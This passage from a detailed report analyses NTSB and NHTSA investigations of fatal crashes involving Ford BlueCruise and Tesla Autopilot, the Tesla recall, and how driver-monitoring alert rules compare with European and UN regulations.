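| Ford | Let a 0.2-second glance reset the timer; sold hands-free driving at speeds where the car could not reliably detect stopped vehicles | Made speed assistance optional, with a 20 mph allowance; allowed hands-free driving in work zones; did not distinguish a phone from the road; had the same braking limits |
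| Others | The Honda had stopped in a traffic lane | The Prius had broken down, the Elantra had stopped behind it, and there was little room to pull over |

These factors pass the but-for test with different degrees of certainty. Neither crash would have happened without a stopped vehicle, but the NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had heart disease, and his blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit of 0.08, enough to make some people unconscious.

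In Philadelphia, one car broke down and another driver stopped to help, which left two cars stopped in the lane. The work zone had no right shoulder, and its left shoulder was 4.5 feet wide, narrower than a car. The NTSB ruled out highway factors, noting that the signs were appropriate and the lanes were open. Still, a wider shoulder might have given the Prius's driver somewhere to stop.

The San Antonio driver's return to the screen is the clearest case of a driver's choice contributing to a crash, since he would have had time to stop if he had kept watching the road after the later alert. Slowing to 45 mph would have given the Philadelphia driver more time and brought her car into the speed range where its emergency braking had done well in tests.

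The effect of changes by Ford is harder to judge. A stricter timer would have given the San Antonio driver more alerts, but he had already gone back to looking at the screen after two. Better detection would have been more certain to help, if Ford could have built it in 2022. Limiting the car's speed in the work zone looks like the most practical change Ford could have made, because the car already had a camera to read signs and could control its speed. The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, but this played no part in these crashes because the braking system was on in both cars.

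Congress had ordered the government to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. NHTSA missed that deadline, but a rule issued on time would still have come too late for these crashes.

### Ford's response

In a statement printed in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026), Ford said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents", and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration".

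The first claim, "no equipment failures," is defensible if it means that no part that drives the car broke. The NTSB found no mechanical defects in either Ford and considered the failure to brake unsurprising given the technology's limits. But the claim is too broad as worded, because the BlueCruise module in San Antonio failed to record the crash. NHTSA, which decides whether BlueCruise has a safety defect, was still investigating. The NTSB's findings also list several "implementation deficiencies" in BlueCruise, all of them design choices.

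The claim about alcohol is misleading for the San Antonio crash. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver, although nobody tested his blood, and the NTSB ruled out intoxication as a factor in his driving. The drunk driver was the man in the stopped Honda, and the NTSB said only that his impairment might have contributed to the crash. Shepardson reports a more accurate version of Ford's position, that the Mach-E's driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

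Ford also told CarPro that BlueCruise is comparable to many other carmakers' systems. The NTSB partly agreed. It praised Ford for limiting hands-free driving to mapped highways and for monitoring drivers with a camera, which it considers better than relying on steering-wheel sensors alone. It also noted that IIHS and *Consumer Reports* had rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. This is evidence that Ford was not unusually careless, but a weakness shared by many cars can still cause crashes.

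## What have investigations of Tesla Autopilot found since 2016?

Before the Ford crashes, the NTSB investigated four crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, and NHTSA later reviewed 956 reported crashes. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring system. The cars in the four NTSB cases monitored the driver's attention with a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel, rather than by tracking the driver's eyes.

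### Williston, May 2016

On a divided highway near Williston, Florida, a truck coming the other way turned left in front of a 2015 Model S. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and passed underneath it. The impact tore off the roof and killed the 40-year-old driver.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. In that time the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed six of those messages with a chime. The matching numbers suggest he touched the wheel mainly when prompted. Each touch restarted the warning sequence, and above 45 mph the next message could come as much as 5 minutes later.

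The 25 seconds show what he did with his hands but not where he was looking. The NTSB called steering force a poor substitute for measuring attention, because a driver can watch the road with his hands in his lap or hold the wheel while reading a text. His failure to react to the truck is better evidence that he was inattentive. The two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, although the truck became a hazard only when it began to turn. His last input was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash. Investigators found no sign that he was using a phone or laptop, but the crash had damaged some of his devices too badly for them to be sure, and they never learned why he was inattentive.

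The car did not detect the truck, so it neither warned the driver nor slowed down. Neither Tesla nor any of the other companies NHTSA asked had designed their emergency braking for crossing traffic. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways with entrance and exit ramps. This highway had ordinary junctions, yet the software would have let him use Autopilot there at up to 90 mph.

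According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. The agency also found that Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by permitting "prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and uses that Tesla had warned against.

NHTSA had already closed its own investigation in January 2017. It found no defects in the "design or performance" of Autopilot or the emergency braking, and no incidents in which either system failed to perform as designed.

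### Culver City, January 2018

A Model S was following another vehicle in a carpool lane in Culver City, California, when the vehicle ahead moved right to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated and hit the fire truck at about 31 mph, according to the Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019). Victor and colleagues staged a very similar situation on their test track.

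The collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react, and the emergency braking did not engage. The car detected no hands on the wheel, and the driver neither braked nor steered. E&E News' *Feds* reports that the radio, a bagel, coffee and possibly a phone had distracted the driver, who never saw the fire truck. The truck was empty, and the driver reported no injuries.

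This time the NTSB included Autopilot's design in the probable cause. It found that the driver did not respond because he was inattentive and relied too much on the car, that Autopilot's design had let him stop attending to the road, and that he had used the system in ways Tesla warned against.

### Mountain View, March 2018

In Mountain View, a 38-year-old man was driving his Model X to work along Highway 101 when he reached an exit that splits off to the left. Autosteer lost track of the correct lane and, without an alert, steered the car into the paved wedge between the exit and the highway. With no vehicle ahead, the car sped up towards the speed he had set earlier and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The collision warning and emergency braking did not activate because Tesla had not designed them to detect such a barrier. The driver did not respond either, most likely because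 he was distracted by a game on his phone.

The end of the barrier had a crash attenuator, a device that crumples to absorb an impact, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier. The highway patrol had not reported the damage. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working. The damage to the attenuator was therefore probably a but-for cause of his death, but not of the crash.

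The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Autopilot steering the car out of its lane "due to system limitations" and the driver failing to respond because he was distracted and relied too heavily on Autopilot. It listed the car's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor, saying this had made it easier for him to become complacent.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

The last of the four crashes closely resembled the first. Before dawn in Delray Beach, Florida, a truck pulled out of a farm driveway without fully stopping at the stop sign. A Model 3 traveling at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone went under the trailer, and its 50-year-old driver died.

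The driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). The car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, so he seems to have let go about two seconds after turning on Autosteer. Similarly, Tesla owners in the highway study drove hands-free more often as soon as they switched Autopilot on. The driver's wife, who had ridden with him while he used Autopilot, described him as vigilant.

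Tesla had shortened its warning intervals after Williston, but at 69 mph the first warning would still have come after about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile. A European rule of the time called for a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, but that would not have helped the driver either. A timer short enough to catch this lapse would annoy every driver who loosened his grip.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. But there was less time to react than in Williston. Security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about 4 seconds before the crash, and the truck moved into the road only after that. A car going 69 mph travels about 400 feet in 4 seconds.

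### How the wording changed

| Crash | Date of finding | Probable cause | Where the car's design appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | September 2017 | Truck driver's failure to yield; car driver's inattention from overreliance | Contributed to the overreliance |
| Culver City | September 2019 | Driver's lack of response; Autopilot's design; use against Tesla's guidance | In the probable cause |
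| Delray Beach | January 2020 | Truck driver's failure to yield; car driver's inattention from overreliance | Contributed to the crash |
| Mountain View | February 2020 | Autopilot steering out of its lane; driver's lack of response from distraction and overreliance | System limitations in the probable cause; monitoring contributed to the crash |

The NTSB mentioned the design from the start but gave it more weight over time, though not steadily. The Williston and Delray Beach crashes are the fairest comparison because they were so similar. In 2017 the NTSB found that the design had contributed to the Williston driver's overreliance on Autopilot. In 2020 it found that the design had contributed directly to the Delray Beach crash, and it added two more contributing factors: Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking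 that carmakers set such limits.

The wording was most likely harsher because the NTSB had already asked for both of these things after Williston, well over a year before the Delray Beach crash. Five other carmakers told the NTSB what they were doing to monitor drivers better, but Tesla never officially replied. NHTSA answered that it had no plans to develop such a check and would act if it found a defect trend.

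During the NTSB's Mountain View investigation, Tesla said that limits on operating conditions do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", and that Autopilot is safe on divided and undivided roads if the driver stays attentive. This position is coherent but hard to reconcile with the manual, which says Autosteer is only for highways and limited-access roads. The stretch of road around the Delray Beach crash had 34 side roads and driveways in 5 miles. Tesla's position also depends on the driver's judgement about when to rely on the car, and that judgement had failed.

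### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

In its Mountain View report, the NTSB also said that NHTSA's defect investigators had "failed to thoroughly investigate" how drivers were misusing Autopilot. Crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working later prompted NHTSA to open an investigation. In June 2022 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis, EA22002, covered about two million Teslas and ended in April 2024.

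Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use. They studied 446 closely, using video, event recorders and data logs. For the other 510, which came from the crash-reporting order, they relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives, with video and logs for some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
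|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA drew its conclusions from 467 of the 956 crashes, those in the first three rows, and set the rest aside. News stories often give the 956 figure alone, which makes it sound like a count of Autopilot's failures.

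Drivers can accidentally switch off Autosteer by pulling hard enough on the wheel, but the cruise control stays on. Because the car keeps its speed, a driver who has not noticed the change may think Autosteer is still steering. Of the 55 crashes following accidental cancellations that NHTSA studied closely, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override.

### How much warning drivers had

The 211 frontal collisions included all 13 fatal crashes among the 467. NHTSA says an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid each of the 211 or make it less severe.

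That description overstates the measurements. Investigators studied 143 of the 211 crashes closely, and for 109 of those they had enough data to work out how long the hazard had been visible.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In the 59 crashes in the top two rows, a driver who was watching would very likely have reacted. The 2-to-5-second group is more mixed, because at highway speed a driver who has just looked up takes roughly 2 seconds to start braking. For the shortest group, NHTSA argues only that a prompt reaction would have made the impact less severe.

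Drivers seldom reacted in time. In 135 incidents with usable data, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% steered that late or not at all. NHTSA describes a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in which a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. The circumstances were much like those of the Williston crash seven years earlier.

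These percentages come only from crashes, so they don't measure how often Tesla drivers look up and brake in time. NHTSA did show that the drivers who crashed had met Tesla's monitoring requirements for engagement but were still not watching well enough to react.

### Weak checks on a permissive system

NHTSA also asked other carmakers for information and drove their Level 2 cars. It concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with automation that would do much of the driving in many places.

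Tesla's steering also differed from that of the other cars NHTSA tested. When a driver tried to adjust the Tesla's course by hand, the wheel resisted, and enough force switched Autosteer off. The other cars let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring by themselves, but a Tesla driver who made a small correction had to switch the system on again. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. George and colleagues' simulator study, in which resistance from the wheel reduced drivers' sense of control, gives this view some support. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other makers tend to use words like "assist" or "team".

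NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, argues that drivers came to trust Autopilot because it was easy to switch on and took firm control of the car. Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for that much trust. As a result, drivers expected the car to handle more than it could, which "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role.

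On this reasoning, weak driver monitoring and the ability to operate almost anywhere need not be defects on their own. If a car's automation worked only in slow traffic on mapped highways, drivers would have fewer chances to crash, even with weak monitoring. Automation that worked almost anywhere might be acceptable if it reliably detected when the driver stopped watching.

The conclusion also reverses NHTSA's 2017 conclusion, though NHTSA does not describe it that way. After the Williston crash, NHTSA counted it in Tesla's favour that the systems had performed as designed. By 2024 it found fault with the design itself. The NTSB had reached much the same view of Autopilot seven years earlier on the evidence of one crash, while NHTSA had hundreds.

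The comparison with other makers is the weakest part of the case. It is based on expert judgement of design features, and NHTSA published neither scores nor the names of the rival cars. NHTSA also says that Tesla's telematics do not fully explain why its crash reports differ from other companies', because most of the others rely on customers to report crashes. That argument is weak, because those companies probably miss many crashes.

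### The recall

In December 2023, before NHTSA closed its investigation, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars that the investigation covered. In its recall filing, number 23V838, Tesla said that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with five parts, which are listed in NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The update had reached 98.8% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

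| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer without realising | An optional setting under which the override also cancels cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements on the approach to traffic controls |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers disengage later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car can use a cabin camera |
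| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Most of these changes strengthen the checks on the driver. The NTSB had been requesting since 2017 that Autopilot be prevented from working on roads it was not designed for, and none of the changes does this. The stricter requirements near traffic controls would probably not have applied in Williston or Delray Beach, because in both places the Tesla was on a main road with no signal.

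### Why NHTSA reopened the question

NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons for the new inquiry.

NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars with the update, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed accidental cancellations. It is not possible to tell from these figures whether the update helped. The 20 crashes occurred over about four months, compared with 216 of the same three types, or 18 a month, in the year to August 2023. But Tesla installed the update gradually, NHTSA's count was preliminary, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot.

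In the agency's own tests, which were also preliminary, engineers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. A driver who blocked the camera might therefore have escaped much of the update's benefit.

Drivers could also decline or undo part of the remedy. On cars already on the road, the setting meant to prevent confusion about Autosteer was off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and could turn it off again, even while driving. This is a strange way to fix a safety defect, because the people least aware of the problem are the least likely to look for the setting. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after activation, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

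Tesla released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and crashes in turn-only lanes. NHTSA asked why the recall did not include them, since they addressed problems the agency had raised.

NHTSA appears not to have published a result by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query.

### Full Self-Driving

EA22002 and the recall query resolve few questions about Full Self-Driving (Supervised). NHTSA set aside 75 crashes involving the system's earlier Beta version in EA22002 and excluded the system from its questions in the recall query.

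NHTSA has two other investigations open. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that one began in 2024, after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. The other, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations and covers 2.9 million cars. Condon reports 58 incidents, with more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

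Both investigations are mainly about what the car does. The visibility case also concerns the driver, who may not realise that she needs to take over if the car does not warn her that visibility is too poor for its cameras. But NHTSA does not seem to have published any finding on how well drivers pay attention under Full Self-Driving, or on how well the car monitors their attention.

In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Transportation Secretary about 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera or when drivers wear sunglasses or hats. The videos can't show how common sleeping is, and some may be staged. But if even a few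 are genuine, Tesla's monitoring can fail to stop drivers from sleeping, one of the most obvious forms of inattention.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla responds that both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, and that its cars crash less than others. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports the strongest version of the safety claim in its headline.

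Tesla told drivers to supervise, and the ten pages on driver assistance in its 2016 owner's manual contained 16 warnings. The investigations show that telling them was not enough, and Tesla concedes this in its recall filing. The Williston driver got seven messages in 37 minutes and carried on, and the drivers in the crashes NHTSA investigated had met the car's own requirements. This does not clear the drivers, since the NTSB named their inattention in all four of its cases. Courts decide how much each side should pay, and one has heard a case over a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash in Key Largo, Florida.

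The investigations are much weaker evidence against the claim about crash rates. The NTSB studied four crashes, and NHTSA's data on 956 crashes did not include the number of miles driven, so neither agency showed that a Tesla on Autopilot crashes more often than one driven by hand. The investigations did give reasons to distrust Tesla's figures. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla's telematics had missed. The telematics mostly register crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and in 2021 airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes reported to American police.

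NHTSA's finding could stand even if Tesla is right about the rate. A car with the best crash record on the market would still need a recall if its brakes sometimes failed. Autopilot could also have a defect that led to hundreds of crashes and still have prevented more crashes than it caused. NHTSA did not try to count the crashes that Autopilot prevented.

Tesla has the data to narrow the disagreement. In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles Tesla cars had driven with and without Autopilot, monthly from January 2021 and weekly after the recall, split by whether the car had the recall update.

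## How does a car judge whether its driver is paying attention, and what standards apply?

Sensors in a car do not measure attention directly, so a driver monitoring system measures something that usually goes with it, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointed at the road, and infers attention from that. Halin and colleagues divide the job into two steps, determining the driver's state and deciding how to respond, and find that researchers have concentrated almost entirely on the first. The two Ford crashes suggest that both steps matter. In Philadelphia, the system probably misclassified looking at a phone as looking at the road. In San Antonio, it correctly recorded that the driver kept looking at a screen, but Ford's rule for issuing alerts let him continue.

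### Hands on the wheel

The simplest method uses a torque sensor, which measures how hard something is twisting the steering wheel. A resting hand usually turns the wheel a little, so the software treats a small force as a sign of a hand on the wheel, and a hand on the wheel as a sign of attention. But on a straight road, an attentive driver may hold the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect and get an unnecessary warning. A driver can also hold the wheel without watching the road, as the NTSB noted after the Williston crash.

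Some carmakers put a touch sensor in the rim of the steering wheel. Much like a phone screen, it detects the electrical effect of skin near the surface, so it registers a hand that applies no force. This makes it better than a torque sensor at detecting hands, but no better at detecting where the driver is looking.

Ford's hands-required mode uses both a torque sensor and a camera, and displays its first message after 15 seconds without steering input. In hands-free mode, the driver has to apply some force to the wheel to switch the system on, but after that the system uses only the camera.

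Engineers can also judge a driver by how the car moves, since tired or distracted people tend to drift in their lane or vary their speed. Halin and colleagues point out that this method becomes less useful as automation takes over. For example, speed can't be used to judge the driver while adaptive cruise control is regulating it.

### From a camera image to a slowing car

A camera gives more direct evidence of where a driver is looking, but the software still has to interpret the image. The process has seven steps, and the details of the zones, alerts and braking come from the NTSB's description of the 2022 Ford.

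1. A camera films the driver's face, usually in infrared light so that it also works at night. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which sets out how the European rating programme scores driver monitoring, expects systems to work in anything from bright daylight (100,000 lux) to near darkness (1 lux).
2. Software finds the face, estimates which way the head is turned and locates the eyes. It needs both because people look away in two ways. Euro NCAP calls a look that begins with a turn of the head an "owl" movement, and a look made mainly with the eyes a "lizard" movement. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward and lowers her eyes.
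3. The software works out the direction of the driver's gaze and which zone of the cabin it falls in. Ford's zones include the windshield, instruments, centre screen, side windows and footwells, and only the windshield counts as the road. The gaze direction can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windshield, so the software may confuse the lowest part of the road view with the top of the dashboard.
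4. A timer runs for as long as the driver looks anywhere else.
5. When the timer reaches its limit, the car issues an alert. If the driver is looking at the instruments, where she should see a message, Ford's system displays only that. If she is looking elsewhere, it adds a chime.
6. If she still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent. Ford's system follows a silent message with a chime 3 seconds later, and eventually combines continuous sound with an alert that the driver can feel.
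7. If nothing works, the car brakes. The Ford slows to about 6 mph if it can detect the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, or stops completely if it can't detect the lines.

The car measures which zone the driver is looking at, but the carmaker chooses the rules for the timer and every step after it. Under Ford's rules, for example, a driver who checks a side window before changing lanes starts the same timer as one who looks at her lap, which is one reason not to set the time limit too low.

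### What the camera misses

To solve the problem that the phone test revealed after the Philadelphia crash, a car would need evidence beyond gaze direction, because even a perfect measurement of gaze can't tell whether the driver is looking at a phone or at the road behind it. That evidence could be a view of the driver's hands from a camera mounted higher up, or eye movements that aren't typical of driving.

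Sunglasses may hide the eyes from the camera, depending on how much of the light it uses passes through the lenses. This may differ from how dark the lenses look to a person. Euro NCAP requires systems to work through lenses that let through more than 70% of that light. For lenses that let through less than 15%, the system may stop working as long as it informs the driver within ten seconds. A car can therefore earn full marks for driver monitoring even if its system does not work when the driver wears such lenses. The same exception covers hats, a fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up and a hand at the top of the steering wheel.

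A partial failure may be harder for a driver to notice than a complete one. If the system can track the driver's head but not the eyes, it will detect "owl" movements, where the driver turns their head to look away, but miss "lizard" movements, where only the eyes move. It can still issue some correct alerts, so the driver may think it is working normally.

A camera also can't tell whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), the international rule for Level 2 systems, states that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Researchers have tried to assess drivers' mental states from heart rate, breathing, skin conductance and brain activity, as Halin and colleagues' survey describes. Even a system that detected daydreaming might not have helped some of the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues'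 track tests, because they were probably paying attention.

Some drivers deliberately trick the sensors. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a commentary for the European Transport Safety Council, warns that people can trick cameras as well as steering sensors. Carmakers can make this harder, but a system designed to detect lapses in attention may not stop a driver who is determined to trick it.

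### Two alert rules

Under Ford's 2022 rule, the car alerts a driver after 5 continuous seconds of looking away and restarts the count after a 0.2-second look at the road. But after an alert for looking somewhere far from the road, such as the floor, the driver has to look up for longer to restart the count. Ford told the NTSB that such cases are unusual.

The recorder takes five readings a second, so a 0.2-second look is a single reading. If the software makes decisions at the same rate, one mistaken reading could reset the timer for a driver who never looked up.

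Euro NCAP's rule has two parts, one for a single long look away and one for repeated short looks:

1. If a single look away from the road lasts 3 seconds, issue an alert.
2. Add up the time the driver has spent looking away in the last 30 seconds. If the total reaches 10 seconds, issue an alert.
3. If the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds, reset the total to zero.

These figures come from the NTSB's summary of the October 2025 version. The July 2026 version lets each carmaker choose a limit between 3 and 4 seconds for a single look. It describes the reset as a look long enough for the driver to fully interpret the road situation, and it accepts other ways of detecting repeated glances.

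A driver could watch the road as little as 4% of the time under Ford's rule, or 21% under Euro NCAP's, without ever causing an alert. Under Euro NCAP's rule, she could look away four times for a total of 9.9 seconds, with 0.2-second glances at the road in between, and then look at the road for 2 seconds to reset the total. She would be watching the road for 2.6 seconds out of every 12.5. The Euro NCAP figure assumes that a 0.2-second glance is enough to end a single look away. Euro NCAP's rule is much stricter, but a driver could satisfy it and still watch the road very badly.

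### Both rules applied to the San Antonio crash

The table applies the two rules to the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, counting from the start of the gaze record.

| Looking at | For | Ford's timer at the end of the look | Euro NCAP's total at the end of the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 | 1.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
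| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 | 3.0 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second | 1.0 second | 4.0 seconds |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 0 | 4.0 seconds |

Ford's timer never passes 1.6 seconds, less than a third of its 5-second limit. The first look at the screen may have begun before the record did, but it can't have reached the limit, because the car issued no alert. Euro NCAP's total keeps growing because no glance at the road lasts close to 2 seconds. Even so, neither rule would have produced an alert based on these 5 seconds alone.

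The car alerted the driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for either 5 or 8 seconds. A 3-second limit would have triggered each alert at least 2 seconds sooner, and the second would have come when he was about 1,100 feet from the Honda instead of 880. But he had room to stop at either distance, so an earlier alert might have made no difference.

Euro NCAP's limit on repeated glances seems more likely to have flagged him. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and the limit is 10. But any 2-second look at the road would have reset the total, so whether he exceeded the limit depends on when he last looked at the road for that long. No record shows where he was looking for much of those 30 seconds.

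| Last look at the road of 2 seconds or more | Would Euro NCAP's limit on repeated glances have produced an alert? |
|---|---|
| Before both of the long looks away | Yes, at least 8 seconds before impact |
| Between the two long looks away | Perhaps, but probably only in the last 3 seconds |
| After the later alert | No |

In the middle case, the later long look and the 4 seconds at the end total 9 to 12 seconds. He might therefore have stayed just under the limit, or reached it about 285 feet from the Honda, where he could still have slowed down but not stopped. These figures include only the looks away that the car recorded, and any others would have triggered the alert sooner.

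At least 13 seconds passed between the first alert and the start of the later long look. He probably watched the road for 2 seconds at some point then, although his last few glances were all very short. The NTSB is rightly cautious, writing that the system's failure to count repeated glances "may have been a factor".

If he did look at the road for 2 seconds after the later alert, his pattern of glances was not the only problem. He would have had the Honda in view for that time, on a straight and lit road, and still have gone back to the screen, a mistake that no timer would have detected.

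### What European law requires

The European Union requires a distraction warning in new cars, whether or not they have any automation. The rule has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the car to warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h (31 mph) or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. In difficult conditions that the maker has declared in advance, the car may take another 1.5 seconds to give the warning.

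The warning has to cover only a limited area, mostly more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. This includes the lap and the footwell, but not necessarily a phone mounted on the dashboard or a high central screen. Mütze argues that systems that meet only this minimum will be "virtually useless" because they miss the most important kinds of distraction. He also objects that the longer limit applies at typical town speeds. At just under 50 km/h, a car travels about 80 metres in 6 seconds.

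The official tests are not very demanding either. Authorities can check a system with a single test driver, who by default wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair. Drivers can switch off the warning, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The EU rule is stricter than Ford's on one point, which is that a brief image-processing error must not reset the timer.

This rule may not apply during partial automation, because a carmaker can set the distraction warning to switch off automatically while a Level 2 system with its own suitable monitoring is active.

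The main rule for that situation is UN Regulation 171, which UNECE, the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, brought into force in September 2024. It applies in countries that use UN vehicle regulations, including EU members and Japan but not the United States. It exempts steering systems approved under an older rule, Regulation 79, unless the maker declares them part of the newer kind of system. Mütze explains that the older rule required only a check for hands on the wheel. A driver could go a minute without touching the wheel before the system switched itself off, and at 120 km/h a car travels 2 kilometres in that time.

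Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If a driver looks away and never looks back, the following stages would occur, each at the latest time the regulation allows.

| Seconds since looking away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 | Repeat the request more insistently, with a sound or an alert the driver can feel |
| 13 | Instruct the driver to take over control at once |
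| 18 | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop |

At 70 mph, the car would travel about a third of a mile before it began to stop. If this happens more than once in a trip, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

Regulation 171 is stronger than the EU's distraction rule in one important way, because it counts looking at the dashboard as looking away. Mütze's organisation had proposed this because carmakers might otherwise have argued that a screen showing directions, like the one the San Antonio driver was looking at, is part of the driving task.

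The regulation's basic timer, however, is the same as Ford's. It lets a driver look away from the road for 5 seconds, and a look back of as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again if that is sufficient for the situation. Makers must also have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road, but the regulation gives no figures, so an approval authority has to judge whether a maker's strategy is good enough. The Dutch authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this regulation, Popa reports, but it sealed its review, so outsiders can't examine how it made that judgement.

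Mütze urged governments to reduce the 5-second limit to 3.5 seconds or preferably 2, but they kept it. His main evidence was a 2006 study of everyday driving, which found that looking away for more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. This is a good argument for a shorter limit, but a 2-second limit would trigger frequent alerts. Among the Autopilot drivers whom Morando and colleagues studied, 22% of glances down or to the centre console lasted longer than 2 seconds. An alert at each of these would soon irritate drivers, who might ignore the alerts or stop using the system. A limit on accumulated time looking away seems a better way to detect the San Antonio pattern, because it can tolerate an occasional long glance.

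The UN rules are still changing. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a separate regulation on distraction warnings, which it based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). If the new regulation copies the EU's limits on where the driver must be looking, it will spread their weaknesses. A UN working party has also adopted draft amendments to Regulation 171 that would improve driver monitoring and extend the provisions on hands-free driving. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the other changes would bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving.

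China's industry ministry also proposed a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025, including requirements for driver monitoring.

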